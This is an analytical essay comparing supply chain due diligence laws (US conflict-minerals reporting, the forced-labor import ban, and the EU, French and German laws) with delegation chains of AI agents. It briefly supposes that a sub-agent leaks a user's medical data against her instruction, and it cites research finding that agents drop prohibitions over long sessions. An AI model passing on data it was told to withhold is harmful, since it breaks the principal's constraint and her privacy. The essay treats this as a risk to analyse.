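# Supply chain due diligence laws and what their record suggests about chains of AI agents

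## The task: holding suppliers or agents you cannot see to a constraint

Supply chain due diligence laws require companies to look for harms such as forced labor among the suppliers behind their products, to act on what they find, or to report on it. The duty extends beyond a company's direct suppliers to those it has no dealings with. US conflict-minerals reporting, under section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, relies on public disclosure, while US forced-labor import rules rely on refusing goods at the border. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive sets a general duty of due diligence, which means finding, preventing and reporting harms in the supply chain.

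Chains of AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, for instance by using software tools. One agent can hand part of its task to another, which may hand part of that to a third, and whoever set the task may not know which agents did the work or who owns them. A company with suppliers and a user with agents both want a constraint, meaning a limit on how others may do the work, to be followed several steps down the chain, where they cannot see the work.

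### Two chains

A phone, for example, contains tantalum in its capacitors, small parts that store energy. Diggers at a small mine in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sell tantalum ore to a trader, who sells it to a smelter. A component maker turns the smelter's metal into capacitors, an assembler builds these into phones, and a brand sells the phones. The brand is the buyer, the company at the top of the chain that has the legal duty. A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer, so the assembler is tier 1, the component maker tier 2, the smelter tier 3, the trader tier 4 and the mine tier 5. Suppliers beyond tier 1 are called deep tier, and the buyer normally has no contract with them.

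Each company in this chain has contracts only with its direct suppliers and customers. The brand can set terms for the assembler and take its business elsewhere if the assembler breaks them, but it can't do the same with the trader. The brand also knows less about suppliers further up the chain. According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, smelters treat the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive. Some of the programs that audit smelters therefore tell downstream companies only whether a source counts as high-risk or low-risk, or give them one pooled list of countries for all the smelters in the program. Yet part of what a customer pays for the phone reaches the mine, so the brand helps to pay for what happens there while knowing almost nothing about it. Armed groups have taken a share of this money, for example by taxing miners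 for access.

Real supply chains are more complicated than a single line of six links. One industry representative told GAO that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Some electronic parts go back and forth between two or three factories several times before moving on.

A chain of AI agents can have the same number of parties. A woman asks her assistant to arrange medical treatment abroad and tells it not to share her medical data. The assistant hands the trip to a travel company's booking agent, which hands the insurance to an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent requests quotes from a broker's agent, which has another agent fill in the forms. The last four are sub-agents, agents that receive their task from another agent, and the whole sequence is a delegation chain. The woman is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. She has accepted only the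 terms of the company that provides her assistant.

The fourth sub-agent's knowledge of her wish depends on four other agents having passed it on. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares an agent working alone with one that delegates. In its experiments, the receiving agent sees only the instruction that the delegating agent writes for it, not the original task or the reasoning behind the instruction. The delegating agent may forward the task word for word, rephrase it, split it up or leave out sensitive context.

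Those who delegate work also have a poor view of how it is done further down the chain. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the main agent sends a brief to a sub-agent, which works in a separate context and returns a report. The main agent cannot observe the steps in between. This is deliberate, since searching takes many steps and the main agent has limited attention. Companies contract work out for a similar reason, and a buyer that watched every supplier closely would lose much of what it saves by not doing the work itself. SearchSwarm's sub-agents cannot delegate further, but in a longer chain the same lack of visibility recurs at every link.

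The two cases differ in who is harmed when the constraint is broken. If the insurer's agent leaks the medical data, this harms the woman who set the constraint, so a user like her has her own reasons to want it kept. Forced labor harms workers who have no part in the brand's contracts. It may affect the brand only through the law or its reputation, so a buyer may care only about complying.

### What each law requires

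Congress passed section 1502 in July 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule implementing it in August 2012. The conflict minerals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the rule, according to the SEC's *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012), a company that files reports with the SEC and needs one of these minerals for its products must make a good-faith inquiry into whether the mineral came from the DRC or a neighboring country. If the company has reason to believe it did, and scrap is not the likely source, the company must carry out due diligence on the mineral's origin and chain of custody, the record of who held it at each stage, and file a report. The rule does not forbid companies to buy from mines that armed groups control. Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule still applied to the filings due in June 2026, according to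 Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), although a repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), had reached the House calendar that March.

The forced-labor ban is much older. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 prohibits imports of goods made wholly or partly with forced labor, according to Reed Smith's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act becomes law* (2022). The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which became law in December 2021, added a rebuttable presumption, a legal rule that treats a fact as true until the other side proves otherwise. Since June 21, 2022, CBP, the US customs agency, has had to presume that the ban covers any goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list. To bring such goods in, the importer must follow official guidance, answer every inquiry and show by clear and convincing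 evidence that no forced labor went into them. Not knowing how the goods were made therefore counts against the importer, whereas a company reporting under section 1502 can state that it does not know.

The EU adopted its due diligence directive in June 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to non-EU companies with that much turnover in the EU. These companies must identify and address harms to human rights and the environment in their own operations, in their subsidiaries and along their "chain of activities", which extends back to the extraction of raw materials and includes indirect business partners, firms with which the company has no commercial agreement. They only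 have to take "appropriate measures", which the directive limits to measures reasonably available to the company. The obligations start on July 26, 2029, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*, so the directive has no results yet.

### Origin, conduct and process

These laws impose three kinds of constraint. A constraint on origin limits where a thing may come from, for example by banning ore from a particular province. A constraint on conduct limits how people may treat workers or do the work, for example by banning forced labor. A constraint on process requires a check, for example by having an outside auditor visit the smelter every year.

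Only origin leaves a trace in the goods, and the trace is weak. GAO describes a "geoforensic passport" for gold, developed by the refiner Metalor with the University of Lausanne, which profiles the ore from each mine so that a refiner can compare a shipment with the mine it supposedly came from. This helps while the gold still comes from one place, but once a smelter has melted lots from many mines together, little is left to compare. Conduct leaves no trace in the goods, since a capacitor works the same whether or not a militia profited from the mine. Process leaves paperwork, which travels separately from the goods and which someone can fill in without doing the check.

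Lawmakers care mostly about conduct, but officials can mostly see origin and paperwork, so each law uses something visible as a proxy for conduct. Under section 1502 as the SEC wrote it, a product containing Congolese tantalum may still count as "DRC conflict free" if the mineral did not finance or benefit armed groups. But Congolese origin triggers the extra work, and a company can avoid that work by sourcing elsewhere. In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained of this in a letter to the President, repeating a Rwandan mining minister's phrase about an "Africa-free" minerals market. The Uyghur law also bases a presumption about conduct on geography. The EU directive relies on process, so a company that took appropriate measures has met its duty even if the harm continues.

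The same division applies to the work of AI agents. SearchSwarm's final answers carry citations, so a user can check the origin of a claim. Whether the insurer's agent passed on the woman's medical data concerns conduct, and the policy she receives looks the same either way. A rule that an agent must ask her before paying concerns process, and a log entry is the proof that the agent followed it.

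### How loss adds up over links

If each link in a chain preserves a constraint with probability p, then k links preserve it with probability p^k. Both chains above have five links, so with p = 0.97 the constraint survives with a probability of about 0.86. Over ten links, that falls to about 0.74. Small differences in p have a large effect on longer chains. The probability of surviving ten links is about 0.90 when p = 0.99 and about 0.35 when p = 0.90.

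In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the same calculation to AI agents. If each hand-over loses 3 percent of the principal's intent, 14.1 percent is lost after five hand-overs and 26.3 percent after ten. The 3 percent is an illustration, and they list the rate in real agent chains as an open question. They explain that intent can be lost even when the agent has no interests of its own, because the principal cannot write the objective down completely, the agent acts on inputs the principal never sees, and the principal sees results without the actions behind them. All of this is also true of suppliers, who may also earn more by ignoring the constraint.

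The value of p also varies. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over a long session with one agent, three of the four models with detailed data became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following requirements. "Do not share my medical data" is a prohibition, the kind of instruction that these models followed less over time. In the editing tests of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), longer relays damaged the documents more.

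The buyer's chance of success is lower than 0.86, because the constraint has to travel down the chain and honest evidence has to travel back up. If the evidence suffers the same 3 percent loss at each link, a five-link chain behaves like a ten-link one, and the chance of both succeeding is 0.74. Supply chains also branch, and a ban on goods made even partly with forced labor has to hold at every supplier. If each of 1,000 suppliers complies with probability 0.97, the buyer should expect about 30 not to comply, and the chance that all of them comply is practically zero.

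The formula assumes that links fail independently and that nobody corrects a loss later on. Neither assumption is safe. Five suppliers may rely on the same faulty form, or five agents may run on the same model with the same weakness. In the extreme case, they all keep the constraint or all lose it, and the chain keeps it with probability 0.97 however long it is. This is better for a single chain than independent failure, but when that chain fails, every other chain that uses the form or model fails at the same time, and no link can catch another's mistake.

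Correction is the more hopeful exception. A choke point is a stage, such as smelting, that most of a material passes through and few firms operate. A check there can make up for losses elsewhere. If a check in the middle of the ten-link chain finds and repairs four out of five losses up to that point, the chain keeps the constraint with probability 0.83 instead of 0.74. But smelters also blend material, so one bad lot that passes the check can end up in many buyers' products.

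### A weak duty or a distant tier

The record of these laws can help show what might work among agents, provided one asks why each method failed. If a method failed because every party saw only its neighbor's instructions, that is evidence against using it with agents, which are often in the same position. A method that failed because mines are remote and expensive to visit may still work in software.

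A law can also fail by demanding too little, as section 1502 may have. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not make companies declare their products "not found to be DRC conflict free". SEC staff then dropped the outside audit except for companies that chose to call a product conflict-free, and in 2017 they announced that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due diligence report. Most companies kept filing it, according to Ropes & Gray. The EU directive was weakened before its first day of application. The 2026 revision removed the article that required member states to provide for civil liability when companies breach their human rights duties (Rühl 2026, *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*).

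The letter from the House Financial Services Committee conflates the two explanations. It presents the conflict-minerals rule as unworkable and quotes the law professor Jeff Schwartz in support. But Schwartz blames shortcomings in the original law, the SEC's rules and the companies' own efforts, and a better law might fix some of those. The letter's stronger evidence is the Department of Commerce's admission that it could not determine whether the minerals at particular smelters had financed armed groups. The department had the same difficulty as the companies, even though it had no reason to avoid finding out.

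Comparing cases helps to tell the explanations apart. Gold and tin fall under the same duty, but tracing schemes cover gold less well because it is harder to trace. Where results differ between the two metals, the wording of the law is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The Uyghur law puts a far heavier burden on an importer than section 1502 puts on a company that files a report. A failure that appears under both laws probably comes from the distance between the buyer and suppliers deep in the chain, and stricter wording alone would not remove it.

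## Passing the constraint down by contract: the EU due diligence directive

The phone brand can try to extend its requirements to the mine by putting a flow-down clause in its contract with the assembler. The clause obliges a supplier to impose the same requirements on its own suppliers. An assembler that signs one must write the ban on forced labor into its contract with the component maker, which must write it into its contract with the smelter, and so on down to the mine. Each supplier in the chain answers to a customer that can stop buying from it.

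The EU directive makes such clauses one step in a longer procedure. It does not apply yet, so evidence on how that procedure might work comes from older French and German laws and from research on suppliers.

### What a company must do, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) first requires a company to have a due diligence policy. After consulting its employees, the company writes a code of conduct for itself, its subsidiaries and its business partners, and reviews it at least every two years.

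The next step is scoping, in which the company uses only reasonably available information to identify the general areas of its business and its chain where harm is most likely and most severe. At this stage, the phone brand would read what others have published about mining in the eastern DRC or working hours in electronics factories, rather than send out questionnaires. It could mark tantalum mining as a high-risk area without knowing the name of any mine.

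The company then assesses those areas in depth and may ask its business partners for information, but only what it needs. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. Where several partners could answer, it should, where reasonable, ask the one closest to the likely harm, so a question about tantalum should go to the trader or the smelter before the assembler. Partners may withhold trade secrets, but not the names of their own suppliers when the company needs those names and can justify the request. On paper, this removes a smelter's main excuse for hiding its sources, but the directive does not require a smelter outside the EU to answer a brand with which it has no contract.

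A company that cannot deal with every harm at once must start with the most severe and most likely. The authorities cannot fine it merely for leaving less significant harms until later.

To prevent harm, the company draws up an action plan with deadlines and indicators if the problem is complex enough to need one. It may also have to invest in facilities, change its own purchasing practices, work with other companies, or support small suppliers, for example with loans or a guarantee of continued orders. How much the company must do depends partly on how much influence it has over whoever causes the harm.

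The same list of measures includes the flow-down clause. Where relevant, the company must "seek", meaning ask for, a contractual assurance from its direct partner that the partner will follow the code of conduct, including by obtaining matching assurances from its own partners. If other measures fail, the company "may" also seek an assurance from an indirect partner, so a contract between the brand and the smelter is optional.

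The company must verify compliance with any assurance it obtains, and may use independent auditors or an industry scheme to do so. It must give small and medium-sized suppliers fair terms and pay for auditing them.

Complaints give a company a second way to learn of harm. Workers, other people affected, their representatives and trade unions can complain to the company about harm anywhere in its chain of activities. If the complaint is well founded, the harm counts as one the company has identified, and the company must act on it. A miner's complaint can therefore reach the brand without passing through the trader, the smelter, the component maker and the assembler.

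If harm has already occurred, the company takes much the same steps to end it. The company must remedy any harm it caused, alone or jointly with others. If only a supplier caused the harm, the company can choose whether to provide a remedy.

Suspension is the last resort. If other measures fail, the company must not enter into new business with the partner or extend existing business. It must also suspend existing business where the law governing the contract allows it, and try a stronger action plan if that has a reasonable chance of success. As long as the plan has that chance, the authorities cannot penalize the company merely for keeping the partner. Before suspending, the company must consider whether leaving would do manifestly more harm than the problem itself, which has been a serious risk in some mining regions. The rule covers partners when the harm arose in their own supply chain,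 so the brand could suspend the assembler over conditions at the mine, which gives the assembler a reason to care about suppliers it doesn't deal with directly.

Under the European Union directive, a company may be liable in national law even if it has used contract clauses, outside auditors or an industry scheme.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, narrowed most parts of this procedure.

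| | 2024 text | Text since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Civil liability | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Last resort | Suspend, and in severe cases end the relationship | Suspend |
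| Check on whether measures work | At least every year | At least every five years |
| Questions to smaller partners | No special limit | Under 5,000 employees, only if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere |

According to the European Parliament's summary, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the act is meant to simplify the rules to make the EU more competitive. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which criticizes the change, points out that the 2024 text was already a compromise that included protections for small and medium-sized companies.

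The loss of the common liability rule matters less for deep-tier suppliers than it may seem, because the 2024 rule did not hold a company liable for damage that only its business partners had caused. Much of the harm at a distant mine would have fallen under that exception. The rule mattered more where a company contributed to the harm itself, for instance through its purchasing. Rühl argues that member states should create such liability anyway and ensure that victims can pursue their claims effectively in European courts. Where national law makes a company liable, victims still have a right to full compensation and at least five years to sue, and courts can still order the company to hand over evidence.

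The size thresholds may change again. The Commission must report by July 2031 on, among other things, whether the law should cover companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover after all. It must also publish guidance on model contract clauses and on how to carry out due diligence by July 2027. In the Business and Human Rights Centre's *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*, specialists in the field ask the Commission not to delay that work.

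Trade politics adds to the uncertainty. In its Turnberry trade deal with the United States, the EU committed to ensuring that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade (García Esteban, 2026, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*). New Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that European companies need for their assessments. These rules may be the bigger obstacle for a brand whose smelter is in China, because even a willing supplier may break the law by answering the brand's questions.

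### Stopping at tier 1 or following the risk

The most disputed part of the amendment was how far along its supply chain a company has to look. In February 2025 the Commission proposed that companies should normally assess only their direct partners in depth. They would have to do the same for an indirect partner only if they had "plausible information" about harm there.

There were practical reasons for this limit. A company can question and put pressure on its direct suppliers, but it may need months to find out who its tier-4 suppliers are. Supporters of the limit also worried about small companies, which receive long questionnaires from large customers even when the law does not cover them. Flow-down clauses were meant to reach the rest of the chain, with each tier responsible for the next.

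Opponents replied that the worst harm usually occurs in mines and on farms, far from tier 1. Under the proposal, a German phone brand would have had to look closely at its office caterer, with which it has a contract, before looking at a tantalum mine. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies that cannot do everything at once should instead start with the most severe harm, wherever in the chain it occurs.

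The proposal also gave companies a reason not to look for problems, since only plausible information would trigger the duty and a company that asked few questions would have less to do. A company could also avoid the duty by putting a trading firm between itself and a risky supplier, which would move that supplier from tier 1 to tier 2. The Commission anticipated this and made an exception for artificial arrangements, but a regulator would have had to prove that an arrangement was artificial.

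The opponents of the tier-1 limit won, and scoping in the final text covers the whole chain of activities. Supporters of the limit got two concessions. If harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas, the company may start with those that involve direct partners, and smaller partners have the protection against questions described above. This is probably the better compromise, because much of the complaint about burden concerned questionnaires, and limiting them addresses that directly without turning companies' attention away from the mines. Member states cannot restore the tier-1 limit for the companies covered, because they may not depart from the directive's rules on identifying harm.

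### France: a better plan after six years

France passed its vigilance law in March 2017. It requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish and carry out a plan that maps risks, assesses subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, and sets up a channel for alerts. The plan must cover suppliers with which the company has an "established commercial relationship", a phrase that fits a long-standing direct supplier much better than a mine five tiers away.

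No regulator checks the plans. The Constitutional Council struck the proposed fines from the law before it took effect, so enforcement depends on someone being willing to sue.

The first judgment on the merits came in December 2023, more than six years after France passed its law. A trade union had sued the postal group La Poste over undocumented workers at subcontractors of its parcel business. The Paris Judicial Court ordered La Poste to map its risks precisely enough to rank them and to base its subcontractor checks on that map. It refused to order specific measures against illegal employment or to make La Poste publish a list of its subcontractors. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2025. The workers were in France, close to the company, and had a union to speak for them, but the case still led only to an order to write a better plan.

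### Germany: a trial of the tier-1 rule

The German supply chain act took effect in January 2023 and since 2024 has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. It is close to the rule the Commission proposed for the whole EU. A company must analyze the risks at its direct suppliers every year, but has to look at indirect suppliers only when it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation. The act's preventive measures also include flow-down, in which the direct supplier assures the company that it will address the company's expectations along the supply chain.

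Many companies responded by sending their suppliers new clauses to sign. BAFA, the federal office that enforces the act, then issued guidance saying that a company cannot transfer its legal duties to a supplier by contract. The law firm Linklaters complained that this guidance left companies with more questions than answers. The complaint has some force, since the act itself tells companies to seek contractual assurances. But it is reasonable to treat seeking assurances differently from transferring duties. A supplier can promise not to use forced labor, but a promise to do the buyer's due diligence mostly lets the buyer blame the supplier.

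In 2024 BAFA carried out 851 checks on its own initiative and found good or very good implementation at the large majority of companies, according to Green members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), which prints their questions with the government's answers. Between January and May 2026 BAFA completed 164 routine checks and found a violation in 14 of them. But since November 2024 the routine checks have concentrated on whether a company regularly analyzes its risks and has a policy statement. These checks assess the buyer's procedures, so a company can pass with a careful risk analysis while a plantation that supplies it underpays its workers.

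*The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026) is the best collection so far of evidence from further down the supply chain. The report, written for the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor, draws on 21 interviews with people from unions, companies, associations and civil society. In one case, a haulage company had not paid a truck driver for four months and refused to pay even after a union advice network stepped in. The driver then complained to the company's customers, which the act covers, and the company paid at once. On banana plantations in Ecuador and Costa Rica, unions filed complaints against four German supermarket chains. One supplier then paid back wages, another stopped using employment agencies, and workers supplying a third chain now receive the legal minimum wage. Two of the four chains have refused to take effective measures that involve the workers.

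The act has also had some effect at mines. After reports of high arsenic levels near a Moroccan cobalt mine that supplies a German carmaker, BAFA intervened, and measures to limit the damage were apparently taken immediately. Several energy companies looked into bauxite mining in Guinea, contacted the affected communities and are now working on ways to restore the land.

Campaigners selected these cases to show that the act works, and Schufft does not claim that they amount to a full assessment. There was often other pressure at the same time, including strikes and publicity. Even so, in most of the cases a driver, a union or a campaign group bypassed the intermediate suppliers and used the complaints procedure to tell the buyer, which then used its commercial weight. The buyer did not learn about the problem through flow-down, with a clause passed down the chain and suppliers reporting honestly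 back up it.

Only people who know whom to complain to can use that route. Members of the Bundestag pointed out in another set of questions to the government that companies need not disclose their supply relationships and that BAFA publishes no list of the companies the act covers. Many workers therefore cannot tell which German companies they produce for, or whether the act covers them. Brot für die Welt's *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a review of the first two years by a Protestant aid organization, concludes that complaints brought hardly any effective remedy. In 2026, BAFA had received 137 applications to act by June 25 and had completed only three procedures. One ended with official recommendations, one in a rejection and one without a result.

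Enforcement has shrunk, though the law remains in force. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to relax the act, and the economics ministry, without waiting for parliament, told BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. BAFA had expected to do about 1,100 routine checks in 2025 but opened 308. In the first five months of 2026 it began 13 checks on its own initiative, all in response to tips. It closed 11 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025 and three in the next eight months, though a closed proceeding does not necessarily mean a fine.

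The broadcaster ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that by August 2026, only 38 people were checking supply chains in a department with 101 posts. The department had lent many of the others to unrelated work, such as subsidies for electric cars. Parliament had still not voted on the bill. According to Schufft, people who work with the act agree that years of debate about weakening it have already slowed companies down, and that some companies have cut jobs and halted measures because they expect it to be weakened.

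In July 2026 Germany's governing coalition decided to transpose the EU directive one-to-one, so the German law would apply only to companies above the EU's new thresholds. The headline of *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number of companies still covered at 150. The directive has a clause against using it to lower existing protection, but the 2026 amendment lets member states adjust their existing due diligence laws, in particular their scope, to match the directive.

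Part of the German record is therefore of little use for judging contracts. Weak results since autumn 2025 may be due only to half the office's staff working elsewhere. The earlier cases are more informative, because the law was in full force and buyers had good reason to expect a fine.

### Why a supplier signs the clause and does not pass it on

Under a flow-down clause, the assembler has to comply with the constraint in its own factory and make its suppliers comply too. Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues (2016), in *Sustainability in Multi-Tier Supply Chains*, call this a double agency role, because the first-tier supplier acts as the buyer's agent in both. They studied three supply chains in depth, in different institutional settings, to see when suppliers perform each role, and concluded that a buyer has to reward the two separately. A supplier that improves its own factory to satisfy the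 buyer may still do nothing about its suppliers, since the buyer seldom sees what happens at their sites. It also matters whether the supplier has the resources for the second role and whether the buyer's purchasing and sustainability departments want the same thing.

In *A More Sustainable Supply Chain*, Villena and Gioia (2020) studied buyers that rely on their suppliers to pass standards down from tier to tier. They examined three multinationals with a reputation as sustainability leaders, along with nine of their top-tier and 22 of their lower-tier suppliers. Many of these suppliers violated the multinationals' standards. Lower-tier suppliers were the least equipped to comply, and often lacked the expertise or did not know what the standards were. Some of the pressure came from the multinationals themselves, which placed orders that exceeded a factory's capacity or set deadlines it could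 meet only with heavy overtime. Three networks are too few to show how common such failures are, but ordinary buyers are unlikely to do better than buyers known for sustainability.

Clothing brands usually forbid a factory to pass an order to another factory without permission, since they have inspected only the first. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) analyzed more than 30,000 orders from a company that manages supply chains for brands and retailers, and found that factories had subcontracted 36 percent of them without authorization. The best predictors were whether the factory had done it before and how hard the buyer had pressed on price. The buyer's reputation and the factory's workload mattered less. For orders not used to build it, the study's model correctly predicted whether the factory would subcontract in more than 80 percent of cases.

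These orders come from one intermediary, so the 36 percent is not an industry-wide figure. An unauthorized factory may treat its workers well, but it has signed nothing with the brand, and the brand does not know it exists. If a constraint had a 0.64 chance of surviving each link, instead of the 0.97 used earlier, it would have a 0.41 chance of surviving two. The accuracy of the predictions also undermines the excuse in the paper's title. A brand with access to its order data could often have guessed which orders would go to unauthorized factories, and its own bargaining over price helped send them there.

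Cost explains much of this behavior. To pass a clause on, the assembler has to find out who supplies its suppliers, negotiate new terms, check them, and perhaps pay more for components from a factory that does not use forced labor. Suppose this costs $30,000 a year and losing the brand's business would cost the assembler $200,000 in profit. Passing the clause on is then worth the money only if neglecting it creates more than a 15 percent chance of losing the business. If the brand bargains the price down until that profit is only $100,000, the threshold rises to 30 percent. A buyer that bargains down its supplier's price therefore leaves the supplier with less money for compliance and less reason to fear losing the contract.

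The supplier also has reasons not to name its own suppliers. If a component maker tells the assembler which smelter it uses, the assembler could buy from the smelter directly or work out the component maker's margin. Naming a sub-supplier is even riskier if that sub-supplier is cheap because it breaks the rules. A supplier with 50 customers may also receive 50 different codes of conduct, and it can't easily impose any of them on a smelter much larger than itself.

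Signing is much less risky for the assembler than refusing, because a refusal loses the order immediately, while a broken promise about tier 3 may never come to light. The contract itself also doesn't restrict what the assembler can hand on, so an assembler bound by strict terms can still hire a workshop with no written terms at all. With AI agents, by contrast, software can enforce the narrowing of authority, the rule that an agent can pass on no more permission than it holds.

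### Clauses that bind the buyer as well

Lawyers who work on supply contracts have tried to change these incentives. The Responsible Contracting Project, based at Rutgers Law School, calls contracts "the legal links of global supply chains", because the commitments in them bind suppliers even where local law doesn't require the same conduct. It objects to the usual contract, in which the supplier guarantees that it and every supplier further up the chain comply with the code of conduct, and the buyer may cancel if the guarantee turns out to be false. A supplier that discovers forced labor at tier 3 then has a strong incentive not to report it.

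Shared-responsibility model clauses replace the guarantee with a duty on both parties to carry out due diligence. The buyer agrees to pay a price that allows for compliance, set realistic deadlines and help the supplier fix problems. If a violation is discovered, the parties first try to remedy it for the people harmed. The buyer ends the contract only as a last resort and with care for the consequences, so a supplier that reports a problem and works on it keeps the business.

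In the example above, the buyer pays part of the $30,000 and makes the $200,000 more secure. The directive pushes in the same direction by requiring companies to adjust their purchasing practices and support small suppliers. The findings on price pressure in clothing also suggest that the clauses address a real cause. But the case for them still rests mainly on an argument about incentives, and a buyer that wants the lowest price can sign them with as little commitment as its suppliers had when they signed the old ones.

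They also run into the original problem one tier further down. The brand promises a fair price only to the assembler. The smelter can afford clean ore only if the assembler passes some of that money to the component maker and the component maker passes some of it to the smelter, but each of them earns more by keeping it.

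## Asking suppliers where materials come from: conflict-minerals reporting

Section 1502 requires a company to find out where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in its products came from. The company usually has no contract with the smelter or the mine, so it asks its direct suppliers, who ask theirs. A supplier can answer without changing whom it buys from or what it pays, so a question ought to get further down the chain than a promise required by a flow-down clause. But after more than a decade of asking, most companies still cannot say where their minerals come from.

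### From the product to the report

The company first works out whether the rule applies to it. According to the SEC, the rule covers companies that make a product or have "some actual influence" over how another firm makes it for them. Putting a logo on someone else's generic charger is not enough. The mineral must also be necessary to make the product or for the product to work. According to Hinckley Allen's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Conflict Minerals*, a mineral counts even if only one of a phone's many functions needs it, and even in trace amounts. Packaging does not count, according to Cooley's *SEC Finally Issues Some Guidance on Conflict Minerals*, so a soup company need not report on the tin in its cans.

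The company then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The rule prescribes no method, but the inquiry must be reasonably designed and carried out in good faith. A company can rely on what suppliers tell it about the smelters that processed its minerals if it has reason to believe them. It may not need an answer from every supplier, according to IAS Plus' *Heads Up — SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals*, but it has to take account of warning signs. If the phone brand finds no reason to believe that its tantalum came from the DRC or a neighboring country, it can meet its duty for the year by filing a short form with its conclusion and a brief description of the inquiry, and posting the description on its website.

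If the brand does have reason to believe this, and the metal probably did not come from scrap, it must carry out due diligence under a recognized framework. Nearly all companies use the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The framework has five steps: set up a management system, identify the risks in the supply chain, respond to them, have independent auditors check the smelters, and report every year.

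The brand publishes the results in a conflict minerals report. The 2012 rule required this report to list the products the company had not found to be "DRC conflict free", the smelters that processed the minerals, the countries of origin, and the company's efforts to locate the mine as exactly as possible. An outside auditor had to examine the report, but assessed only whether the company's procedure followed the framework and whether the company had done what it described, so a company could pass the audit without knowing which mine its tantalum came from.

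### Publicity in place of a ban

Section 1502 requires disclosure but does not ban any purchases. A stricter 2008 bill would have banned imports of certain products containing tantalum or tin ore that abusive armed groups had mined in the DRC, according to the SEC's final rule. Congress chose disclosure to make the public aware of where companies get their minerals and to encourage due diligence. One of the sponsors hoped it would help consumers and investors make better-informed decisions.

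Few consumers will read a due diligence report, but they can understand a label. Under the 2012 rule, a product could be "DRC conflict free", "not found to be DRC conflict free" or "DRC conflict undeterminable". The last label was temporary. Large companies could use it for two years and smaller ones for four, without an audit. After that, a company that still did not know would have had to make the embarrassing declaration that its products had not been found to be conflict-free, and pay for an audit.

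The National Association of Manufacturers sued before that could happen. In April 2014 the appeals court rejected most of the association's objections to the rule, but held that the "not been found" label was compelled speech and violated the First Amendment. About two weeks later SEC staff told companies that they need not use any of the three labels. This also removed the deadline for finding out, so a company can now report every year that it doesn't know.

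The SEC staff's 2017 statement lets companies file only the short form with little fear of a penalty, but it does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring a case. The statement remains in place, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), though companies must still make a good-faith effort to find the country of origin and describe that effort. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* attributes the continued filing of full reports partly to confusion over how to apply the statement.

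People in the industry told GAO that some companies may have stopped filing because they expect no penalty. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials suggested other reasons for the fall, such as mergers and companies leaving the stock market. Outside audits have almost disappeared. Seven companies filed one in 2023, and 114 cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not doing so.

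### How the survey travels

GAO estimates that 95 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers. Of these, 93 percent used the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, which the Responsible Minerals Initiative developed for the industry.

The brand sends the form to the assembler, which buys nothing from smelters and cannot name any. The assembler sends it on to its own suppliers, including the component maker, which does buy from smelters and fills in their names. The assembler then combines the lists from all its suppliers into one form and returns it to the brand, which combines the forms from all its direct suppliers. Unless someone records which smelter's metal went into which part, that connection is lost when the assembler combines the lists. The form also traces materials back only as far as the smelter, so the brand depends on smelter audits and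 on tags attached to bags of ore for anything earlier in the chain.

Of the companies that ran a survey, 42 percent reported that some suppliers had not replied. Some distributors refused to answer because they had not manufactured anything. Of the filing companies, 43 percent reported incomplete or inaccurate answers, and 66 percent cited complex supply chains or a lack of information about individual products. GAO could count only the problems that companies chose to mention, so the true figures are probably higher.

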